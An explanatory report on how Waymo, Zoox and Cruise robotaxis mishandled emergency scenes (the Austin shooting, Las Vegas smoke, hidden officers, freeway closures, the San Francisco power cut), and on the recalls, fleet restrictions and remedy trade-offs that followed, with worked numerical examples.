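Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in Austin's nightlife district. The first 911 call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance heading for the scene. The ambulance took another route. Roger Patterson, an ambulance service commander, described the blockage to two city committees in April, according to The Austin Chronicle.

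A Waymo robotaxi blocked emergency medical crews responding to a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo confirmed that the car was on its way to pick up a rider nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The car had stopped across the street and was inching forward as police arrived, according to AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (2026). An officer got in and told Waymo's operator over the car's speaker system that it had to move, and the car then went into a parking garage. Natario's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (2026) reports that it had blocked the road for more than a minute.

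The ambulance service does not believe the delay affected any patient. Its first crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds, and it sent more than 20 units in all, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. The outcome was partly luck, because blocking the only ambulance on a call could have done far more harm.

The fault was most likely in planning. A car that had detected nothing unusual would probably have driven on to its pickup. This one stopped and then crept forward, which suggests it had detected something it had to yield to or could not pass. Stopping for a siren is often right, but not when the car is blocking the ambulance.

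Perception could still have contributed. For example, the car may have stopped because people were in the road, without ever identifying the ambulance as active. The list of objects that reached the planner would settle the question, but it does not appear to be public.

Two factors outside the driving software also mattered. Waymo let the car continue to a pickup near a mass shooting several minutes after the first 911 call. With a feed of dispatch data, like the one Seattle is piloting, Waymo might have diverted it. Remote assistance also appears to have been slow, because a police officer had to spend time getting a robotaxi out of the road.

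### The Zoox recall over smoke

On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas came to a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The crew had not yet put out cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote assistance worker, whom Zoox calls a "teleguidance tactician", guided it back out in reverse. The crew then closed two of the three through-lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt.

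The recall covers all 105 purpose-built robotaxis that Zoox had on public roads, but not its separate test fleet of converted cars, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. In its first filing, which NHTSA published, Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which could mean either that the car missed the smoke or that it detected the smoke and carried on. NHTSA (2026) states more specifically in its own summary that the software may fail to detect the smoke and so let the car enter an area of low visibility.

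By that account, the fault was in perception, but it may not have been a misclassification. The car missed the smoke, and Zoox does not say whether it also missed a fire engine behind it.

Smoke is hard to handle for a perception model built to draw boxes around objects, because it has no fixed edge or size and a car can drive through it. Lidar often picks it up as a loose cloud of points, but driving software commonly filters out such points so that the car doesn't brake for exhaust fumes or spray. That filter could also remove the first sign of a fire. Zoox left the cause field blank in its filing, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened.

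Zoox wrote that the update "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so its cars could already detect some smoke. The company did not say whether it had retrained a model, changed a threshold or added a rule.

The company also did not describe how it validated the update. It began investigating on 22 June and released the new software to every affected car on 15 July, according to the amended filing published by NHTSA, so finding the cause, writing the update and testing it took at most 23 days.

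To keep cars away from active fires until the update was ready, Zoox strengthened its "existing operational measures". Those measures had evidently not kept the car away on 20 June, perhaps because Zoox had not heard about the fire in time.

After reviewing its records, Zoox concluded that this was the only event of its kind. The hard braking would have made this event fairly easy to find, but a car that drove through thinner smoke past a fire crew without braking would have left much less evidence.

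Driving without another incident is also slow to prove that the update works. The recalled software went into service on 23 April, and Zoox restricted its cars in early July, so there was one known event in about 11 weeks. If the fault were still there and caused one event every 11 weeks on average, the chance of an uneventful 11 weeks would be

e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

That chance would fall to 5% only after about 32 uneventful weeks, in late February 2027. This estimate assumes that the fleet drives as much as before and that one event gives an accurate rate. Zoox would have to rely mainly on recorded, simulated or staged smoke to validate its update before release. Staged smoke on a closed track tests the sensors as well as the software.

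### The officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when a Waymo robotaxi approached. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the intersection looked clear, the robotaxi moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

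Waymo found that its software did not adequately retain an instruction while the person who gave it was hidden from view, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The car had recognised the officer's signal correctly, so more training on hand signals would not have prevented the crash.

This is best classed as a planning fault. While the officer was out of sight, a perception system could be working correctly and detect no officer. The mistake was to treat this as permission to go. If Waymo's design relies on the tracker to store instructions, the failure to retain them may technically be a perception fault, but the repair is much the same.

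The robotaxi probably made a second planning error. It drove into the path of a vehicle it could not see, which suggests it treated the space behind the obstruction as empty. A more cautious planner would have crept forward until it had a clear view, and might have avoided the crash even after losing the instruction.

Waymo's recall, 26E087, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo filed another recall that day, which concerns closed freeway lanes. The two emergency-scene recalls followed very different timetables.

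| 2026 | Zoox, smoke | Waymo, hand signals |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 20 June | 8 May |
| First cars updated | By 15 July | Mid-September |
| All cars updated | 15 July | 6 November |
| Recall filed | 8 July | 19 November |
| Days from incident to full update | 25 | 182 |

The size of Waymo's fleet, about 43 times that of Zoox's, can explain only part of the delay. A staged release takes longer in a large fleet, but this one accounts for only about seven of the 26 weeks. Roughly four months passed before the first car received the update. Waymo's school bus update, by contrast, had reached the whole fleet within 56 days of the first known event. Waymo may have considered a single collision less urgent than a rising number of school bus violations. A change to how long cars wait at intersections might also need more testing, because it could leave many of them stuck.

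The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo meant the update to make its cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency workers at intersections. None of these accounts explains how the new software stores an instruction, when it allows the car to proceed, or how Waymo validated it. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a Waymo spokesperson calling the two recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety.

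### Why a scene is harder than a single vehicle

A fire engine can be recognised wherever it is parked, but no single object defines an emergency scene. Cones may mark a pothole, smoke may come from a food stall, and people in reflective vests may be mending a pipe. A driver recognises the scene from several cues together.

An invented example shows how much the combination matters. Suppose that one city block in 1,000 contains an emergency scene. Smoke is 50 times as likely at a scene as elsewhere, cones are ten times as likely, and people in reflective clothing standing in the road are 20 times as likely. The odds of a scene start at 1 to 999, and each cue multiplies them. With all three cues, they become

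50 × 10 × 20 to 999, or about 10 to 1.

| Cues detected | Probability of an emergency scene |
|---|---|
| None used | 0.1% |
| Smoke | 5% |
| Smoke and cones | 33% |
| Smoke, cones and people in the road | 91% |

The calculation assumes that the cues are independent given whether there is an emergency scene. But they often occur together for other reasons, such as cones and reflective vests at road works, so multiplying them as if they were independent would make the car too confident. A network trained on whole scenes can learn these connections, but training it takes many labelled emergency scenes, which are even rarer in driving datasets than emergency vehicles.

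Smoke is one cue to an emergency, but it can also hide the others. In Las Vegas there were no cones, and smoke obscured the scene behind it. If a detector finds no fire engine, it gives the planner the same output whether the road is empty or full of smoke. The perception system therefore needs to report which parts of the road it cannot see, so that the planner doesn't treat them as clear.

Even a 5% chance of an emergency scene ahead is enough reason for the planner to slow the car. Slowing down adds a few seconds to the trip if the smoke is harmless, while driving on could put the car among a fire crew. Stopping in the lane or turning round is more disruptive, so the planner should require stronger evidence before doing either.

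The car then has to work out where the scene begins and ends, and whether it is already inside. The car in Las Vegas should have stayed out, but the one in Austin was already in an ambulance's way and needed to leave.

An officer's instructions are harder to track than objects when the view is blocked. If a lorry hides a parked car for three seconds, a robotaxi's tracking software can treat the parked car as still there. An officer's signal to stop also stays in force while the officer is hidden, but the officer may end it at any moment, and the robotaxi may not detect the change.

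Suppose passing traffic hides an officer for three seconds on average, with longer gaps increasingly rare (an exponential distribution). A car that keeps following the officer's signal for a fixed time after losing sight of the officer would stop too early in the following share of cases.

| Time the car keeps the instruction | Officer still hidden when it expires |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% |
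| 5 seconds | 19% |
| 10 seconds | 3.6% |
| 20 seconds | 0.1% |

A longer timer prevents more early starts. But if the officer has left, or waved the car on while hidden from it, a longer timer keeps the car stopped in traffic, possibly in front of the next ambulance. A safer rule is for the car to keep following the instruction to stop until it detects a signal to go, or can clearly see that the officer has gone and the traffic lights are working again. If neither happens, the car can alert remote assistance, although remote agents can also make mistakes, as one did in the school bus case of 12 January.

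The car must also judge who has the authority to direct it. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what should happen if someone who is not a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light, or if police direct it onto a road it is not allowed to use. Obeying a stranger's signal to stop usually causes a short delay, but obeying one to go could cause a crash. A cautious system would therefore require much stronger evidence of authority before following a signal to go than a signal to stop.

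### Whether the cars are getting worse

The most direct claim that performance had declined came from Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management. At the spring meeting with NHTSA, she described "backsliding of some things that had improved upon" and more traffic violations, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, which drew on a recording of the meeting. A fire official called stuck cars a safety issue for crews and victims. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that emergency officials also complained that the cars often froze.

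At a separate meeting in Austin, officials said that Waymo's cars don't always respond well to hand signals, particularly from police on motorcycles. Waymo declined to attend. Its spokesperson said the company had already answered the city's questions and would keep working with Austin's first responders.

Waymo's main evidence for its safety is its report of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers quotes. That figure can be true and responders' complaints can also be valid, because a crash count leaves out incidents in which the car hits nothing, such as when one blocked the ambulance in Austin.

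Fleet growth could explain part of what responders noticed. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 driving systems in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. If these figures are close to the size of the fleet, responders would have had about 46% more bad encounters even if each car performed as before. The increase between December and the spring meeting would have been smaller.

Growth explains Carroll's claim less well, because she described particular problems that had improved and then returned. A regression would look like this from outside, and Waymo had introduced one around school buses the previous August. Responders can also observe these failures regardless of what the car detected. But they remember the cars that get in their way better than the ones that pull over, and neither they nor Waymo have published a count of both.

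The lack of a count is an old problem. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported that officials did not know how many times driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly in the city, because the operators did not disclose the number.

Of the three incidents in 2026, only the Zoox one has enough data to estimate even a crude rate. If all 105 cars were in service every day from 23 April to 7 July, the fleet had one known event in about 7,900 vehicle-days. With only one event, the 95% range is wide, from about one per 1,400 vehicle-days to one per 310,000. The true number of vehicle-days was probably lower, which would make the rate higher.

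This rate also doesn't measure how well the software handled smoke. If the fleet met 100 smoky fire scenes in that period, it failed at 1% of them, but if it met only two, it failed at half. Zoox has not published how many such scenes its fleet met.

Waymo identified only one collision linked to the hand-signal fault, but its cars could have moved off too early many times without hitting anything. If, for example, one in 20 early starts ended in a collision, a single collision would suggest about 20 early starts. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times a Waymo car stopped for an officer and then lost sight of them.

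California's new quarterly reports should make it possible to calculate how many times per million miles a stranded robotaxi blocks an active emergency vehicle. To find the share of encounters that go wrong, regulators would also need to know how many emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble. They could estimate that number by matching dispatch records with the cars' routes.

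## Restricting or withdrawing a fleet: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

A regulator can request or order a restriction on a fleet, and it can take effect within hours, long before anyone has found the cause of the fault. California's DMV requested one in August 2023, the day after a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco.

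### The Cruise collision

On the night of 17 August 2023, a Cruise car carrying one passenger entered the intersection of Turk and Polk streets on a green light, Fortune (2023) reported. A fire engine heading to an emergency with its lights and siren on hit the side of the car. The collision set off the car's airbags, and the passenger bumped her head. A firefighter at the scene said the car had not yielded, according to CBS News.

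The next day, Cruise wrote in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) that the car identified the fire engine "almost immediately as it came into view" and detected the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise. Buildings hide the cross street at that corner until a car is very close. The fire engine had also moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. The car detected the risk of a collision and braked, but too late to avoid it.

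By that account, the car classified the fire engine correctly but had trouble predicting its path. Planning was probably also at fault, because the car reached a blind corner too fast to stop. Cruise called its analysis preliminary and had an interest in the result, and the car's log is not public.

Recognising the fire engine only at the corner could be too late, as an invented example shows. Suppose the car approaches at 25 mph and brakes hard 0.3 seconds after the fire engine comes into view. The car needs about 12 metres and nearly two seconds to stop. If the fire engine is also travelling at 25 mph and appears 15 metres from where their paths cross, it gets there in 1.3 seconds. At 10 mph, the car could stop in about three metres.

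The car therefore needed to slow down before the fire engine came into view, and the siren was the only warning it could have had. Cruise did not publish how early the microphones picked up the siren. If they detected it several seconds before the corner, the planner should have slowed the car. If they detected it only as the fire engine appeared, their range was part of the problem, and a better planner would have had to approach every blind corner more cautiously.

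### Halving the fleet

Tech Brew (2023) reported that on 18 August the DMV said it was investigating "recent concerning incidents" and that Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet. The DMV had requested the cut and Cruise complied, according to KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half*, so the DMV did not have to suspend a permit. The terms allowed up to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, even though the collision had happened at night.

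Cruise counted more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, or about 800 a day. Halving the fleet would reduce that to about 400 a day, but each interaction would be just as likely to go wrong.

A general cut makes sense when a regulator does not yet know which situations are dangerous, because it makes all of them less frequent. San Francisco was worried about more than collisions, and by early August the city had received almost 600 reports of incidents involving driverless cars. A narrower restriction might have worked better for the fault in this crash. Cruise could have kept most of its service by routing its cars away from the worst blind corners or limiting their speed whenever they detected a siren.

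*Cruise Robotaxis Upgraded After Fire Truck Crash In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that by mid-October Cruise had updated its fleet's software to handle emergency vehicles better. The public never learned whether the update worked, because a different crash ended the service.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her 20 feet (TechYes, *Waymo nhtsa investigation crash wrong side road*). On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which the California State Assembly identifies as its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere. It also recalled 950 cars because, after some crashes, the software would try to pull over when it should have stayed still. The full withdrawal ended the fleet's exposure to fire engines,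 along with every other road hazard.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions of April and May 2026

Waymo's restrictions in 2026 were narrower than Cruise's in 2023, and for most of the year the company imposed them on itself. It began driverless rides on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The restriction covered only Phoenix, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

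On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that month, said his car sped up among construction signs and lights and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo suspended freeway rides on 19 May, this time in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

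Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days. The cars all ran the same software, so if one misjudged a closure, the next to arrive would probably do the same. Suppose 30 of a company's cars pass a closure each hour and one in ten drives into it. A fleet-wide command sent after ten minutes would come before most of the errors, while one sent after three hours would come after about nine. A restriction that begins the next morning would protect the road crew working the next night, but not the crew working the first night.

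### Recall 26E035 and the return to freeways

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it on 17 June. Waymo said the cars may have put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone, a planning error, or may have failed to recognise the zone, a perception error. Both errors could have happened in the same car.

The new software addresses both faults. It improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote assistance do more if a car gets into one.

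The software also improves the response to authorised emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A car that enters a construction zone without recognising it may therefore respond no better to a police car parked there. The description also does not cover emergency vehicles elsewhere on the freeway.

Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It started returning them to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the suspension. Engadget dates the return to freeways to July, perhaps because Waymo reopened its freeway routes in stages.

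When freeway service resumed, the new software had been in cars that carry customers for at most nine days, and Waymo had offered no driverless freeway rides in that time. Restricting a fleet protects people from the fault, but it also stops the driving that would show whether a repair works, so the company has to rely on simulation, closed tracks and test cars with a person behind the wheel.

### The closed lanes of October and November

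The repair did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. In its next recall, Waymo counted eight between 1 October and 6 November, Rivers reports. Because the count starts in October, it does not show whether the cars had avoided closures over the summer. Waymo had also expanded its service area across the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego in August, which probably brought more of its cars to closures.

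On 6 November Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had marked off with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

Those three incidents show that the new limits left a gap, but they are weak evidence about whether the limits helped. At the earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days, the chance of three or more in the next three days was only about 3%. That figure is right only if the incidents were independent, but three cars on the same day may have met the same closure. If the eight earlier incidents came from four closures and the limits had no effect, the chance that at least one more closure would cause trouble within three days was about 28%.

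### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a separate incident on 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which opens a gap ahead where a crew can clear debris or an accident. A Waymo car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

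The cause is not public, though many reports treated this as a car ignoring the police. The car evidently detected a vehicle ahead, because it tried to go around it. It may have missed the flashing lights and misclassified the patrol car as slow traffic. Or it may have recognised an active police car but applied the rule for a stationary one, which is to move over and pass carefully, and that would be a planning fault.

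The second explanation seems more likely. Several lanes of traffic had slowed behind patrol cars with their lights on, which gave the perception model plenty of time and evidence. A traffic break is also unusual because officers direct drivers by how they move their patrol cars, so the planner would need more than a correct "active police car" label. The improvement in recall 26E035 may not have applied, because the car was not known to be in a construction zone.

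### California's ban and recall 26E086

On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to forbid driverless freeway operation, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into construction zones where people were working, the traffic break, and three cars entering a closure on US 101 near Burlingame.

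The date of the Burlingame incident is uncertain. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives it as 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which would better fit the three incidents of 9 November. If KQED is right, the DMV acted two days after the latest failure, but if the incident happened on 5 November, the department waited six days after it and there were two separate groups of three cars.

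Rules that California adopted in April 2026 gave the DMV more precise powers than it had at the time of the Cruise collision. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The freeway ban kept Waymo's cars out of the dangerous setting without affecting its service on city streets, whereas a 50% fleet cut would have left half the cars free to enter closed lanes.

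The ban covers commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not published a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without error.

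By 17 November Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of 13 operating areas with freeway driving: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A nationwide pause was the consistent choice, since a fault in the shared software could affect cars in any state. If the pause began only when Waymo announced it, its cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin could have used freeways for six days after California had called the practice an imminent hazard.

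Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, the same day as its recall over officers' hand signals. Both recalls cover 4,488 vehicles. According to The Straits Times, the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and said it was still working on a remedy. The cars stay off freeways until the remedy is ready.

### How a restriction reaches the cars

The simplest way for a company to restrict its fleet is to change the routing, which doesn't require changing the perception model or the planner. If the routing software treats every freeway as closed, cars take city streets, and passengers may have longer and more expensive rides. A car already on a freeway when the order arrives should leave at the next suitable exit, since stopping on the freeway would be more dangerous.

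An operator can use maps to make smaller restrictions, such as blocking one ramp during planned construction or one road that tends to flood. It can also restrict service by time or weather, keeping cars off certain roads at night or stopping new trips when heavy rain is likely. The most drastic option is to end driverless service, which means accepting no new passengers, completing current trips or ending them early, and bringing the cars back to their depots.

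Waymo's flooded-road recall combined several of these methods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept driving, so the fault was in planning, not perception. That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

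When Waymo decided on the recall four days later, it had an interim remedy, the restriction, but no repair. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to describe the final remedy. The restriction was quick but incomplete. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Those streets may have been slower roads that the April restriction did not cover, or the weather controls may have missed the rain.

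| Restriction | Prompted by | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise fleet halved | Collision on 17 August 2023 | Agreed the next day |
| Waymo off Phoenix freeways | Six events on 11 and 19 April 2026 | 20 April at the earliest |
| Waymo off roads at risk of flooding | One event on 20 April | Same day |
| Waymo off freeways | Seven events on 18 May | Next day |
| Waymo's tighter limits near closures | Eight events from 1 October | 36 days after the first |
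| California freeway ban | Closed lanes and the traffic break | 5 days after the traffic break |
| Waymo off freeways nationwide | The California ban | Within 6 days |

Sending the command took little of this time. Waymo restricted its cars within a day when it judged one event, or one night's events, serious enough. The response was slower when incidents built up a few at a time and somebody had to decide that they formed a pattern.

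A narrower restriction requires the company to know more about where the danger is. Suppose a fleet meets 50 freeway closures a week and drives into one in 25 of them, or two a week. If maps list 80% of closures in advance and the cars avoid those, ten remain each week, and the fleet still has an incident every two and a half weeks. Taking the cars off freeways prevents all of these incidents, but the company gives up every freeway trip. It also protects against traffic breaks, which no map can list in advance.

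### The San Francisco power cut

All of these restrictions work only if the cars can drive away from the hazard. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the street instead.

The cars could recognise a dark traffic light, and Waymo had designed them to treat it as a four-way stop. But they sometimes asked remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. The cars waited in traffic for answers. The 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of over two minutes, or about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although not every stop was at a signal.

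Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the evidence, but Waymo had written the rule that made the cars request confirmation, and the rule worked only while few cars were sending requests at once.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose that 30 remote agents each answer one request a minute. If the cars send 20 requests a minute, they get answers almost at once. If a power cut doubles this to 40, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are standing in the road waiting for help, and a car that joins the queue then waits ten minutes.

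*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car so that other units could get in. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. In the evening, another blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, after the city had sent two messages asking driverless car companies to avoid the area. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

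The city's dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At the time, the dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on a normal day.

Waymo told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's three documented cases are consistent with that, but its records are incomplete because crews put emergency work ahead of paperwork. The number of stopped cars is also a poor measure of the harm they do, since a single car in a narrow street can hold up an ambulance.

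Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. Suspending service stops new trips but does not clear stuck cars from the street. In 96% of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually, and the city's first responders moved at least two of those cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

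### What a safe remote stop needs

For most dangerous perception faults, stopping every car at once would do more harm than letting the cars finish their trips. At Cruise's 2023 rate, a fleet meets about 33 emergency vehicles an hour. If its cars missed one in 100, they would miss an average of 0.33 during an hour of winding down, and most misses do not cause a crash. Stopping a few hundred cars in traffic lanes could block several emergency crews within minutes. An immediate stop makes sense only if continuing to drive is dangerous almost everywhere, as it would be if the brakes or steering were failing.

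Each car must therefore be able to find a safe place to stop without help. It should clear the intersection, leave the traffic lane if it can, and keep away from fire station exits and narrow streets. It should also keep its sensors running so it can move again if an ambulance needs the space. But the Cruise crash of October 2023 showed that pulling over is wrong after some collisions, so the car needs a separate rule for when someone may be underneath or beside it.

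Restricting or withdrawing a fleet has to work without a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block a street network during an earthquake or fire. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With San Francisco Fire Truck, One Injured* reports that ten Cruise cars stopped on one San Francisco street in August 2023 and blocked it for 20 minutes, which Cruise blamed on wireless problems. A car that needs permission to move becomes an obstacle when it loses the network. A safer design stores the instructions in the car in advance and lets it carry out a cautious default when nobody answers.

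When the network works but the staff are overloaded, the company can reduce the number of questions the cars send. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so the cars don't need to contact remote assistance at each dark signal. In the invented example, removing half of the 40 requests a minute would prevent the queue from forming. But a single wrong instruction would now affect every car, including those at intersections where staff would have told them to wait.

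The company also has to answer the most urgent requests first. In a simple queue, a car blocking an ambulance can wait ten minutes behind cars that are blocking nobody. In March 2026, Waymo told the city that it had begun ranking problems by urgency and had given its hotline staff more training. California's new rules require companies to respond to first responders within 30 seconds, but a quick answer helps only if the person who answers can move the car.

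Stopped cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that this happened to some robotaxis in San Francisco, so staff may need to free them in a particular order. An agent who handles one car at a time may tell it to drive off when the car ahead cannot move. Bringing the fleet back in waves, as Waymo did, reduces this problem and keeps returning cars from filling the streets around the depots.

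Under the new rules, emergency officials can send companies an electronic boundary around an incident. The company then has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave, though the cars may take longer to get out. A car that is waiting for remote assistance or has lost its connection cannot follow the instruction. The rules therefore also require a way for responders to take manual control, which gives them a last resort but takes up a crew's time.

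San Francisco has asked the state to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with local agencies. Such a test would need to reproduce the overload, with hundreds of cars needing remote help at once and part of the network down, because a company could easily pass a drill with five cars. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car or when it would add more, so outsiders cannot calculate how many cars its staff could now help at once.

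## Choosing between retraining, a patch and withdrawal

A company whose cars mishandle emergency vehicles can keep them off certain roads within hours, but its passengers then lose part of the service. A software patch takes days or weeks and retraining usually takes longer. Either may leave some of the fault in place or introduce a new one. The best choice depends on seven quantities:

- Encounters per day: how often the fleet's cars have to respond to an emergency vehicle.
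- Failure rate: the share of those encounters that the cars mishandle.
- Severity: how much harm a failure does, from a few seconds' delay to a collision with a fire crew.
- Time to deploy: how long the company needs to find the cause, build and test the remedy, and get it into every car.
- Share removed: the proportion of failures that the remedy prevents.
- New errors: the failures that the remedy introduces, including those in ordinary traffic.
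- Lost service: the harm to people who would have used the cars.

How much of the problem a fix removes depends on where the fault lies. Retraining the perception model, for example, would have done little about Waymo's school bus fault, which was in prediction and planning.

### An example over 60 days

Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 encounters a day and mishandles one in 200, or five a day. With no remedy, it mishandles 300 in 60 days. A remedy that arrives on day T and removes a share f of the failures prevents

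5 × f × (60 − T).

Retraining takes 40 days and removes 90% of the failures. At five failures a day, it prevents 5 × 0.9 × 20, or 90, in the remaining 20 days and leaves 210. A patch removes only 60%, but it takes five days, so it works for 55 days instead of 20. It prevents 165 failures and leaves 135.

The company can also send the patch first and the retrained model later. The fleet then has five failures a day for five days, two a day for 35 days and one every two days for the last 20:

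25 + 70 + 10 = 105.

An immediate restriction that prevents 80% of the failures until the retrained model arrives does better still. It leaves one failure a day for 40 days and one every two days for the next 20, or 50 in all.

A shorter restriction achieves much of this. If the company lifts it after five days, when the patch is ready, 85 failures remain. The restriction prevents four failures a day before the patch arrives but could prevent at most two a day afterwards, because only two a day would still occur.

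The 60-day window favours the patch, because retraining alone catches up with the patch alone only after 110 days and then does better.

Five days is also optimistic for a patch. Waymo's school bus hotfix reached its cars between 44 and 56 days after the first known event. On that timetable, a patch that prevented 60% of failures once installed would prevent only about 30 of the 300.

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that four of the five daily failures are short delays and the fifth is a near miss with a fire crew, which the company considers 20 times as serious as a delay. If each delay counts as one unit of harm, the total is 24 units a day. A patch that prevents three of the delays removes 60% of the failures but only 12.5% of the harm, while a remedy that prevents only the near miss removes 20% of the failures and 83% of the harm.

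### When the restriction is costly or the patch adds errors

One way to include lost service is to convert each restricted day into the number of mishandled encounters that would be equally bad. The table adds the total to the remaining failures.

| Remedy | Restriction costs nothing | Costs 2 a day | Costs 5 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Retraining only | 210 | 210 | 210 |
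| Patch only | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Patch, then retraining | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Restriction for 5 days, then patch, then retraining | 85 | 95 | 110 |
| Restriction for 40 days, then retraining | 50 | 130 | 250 |

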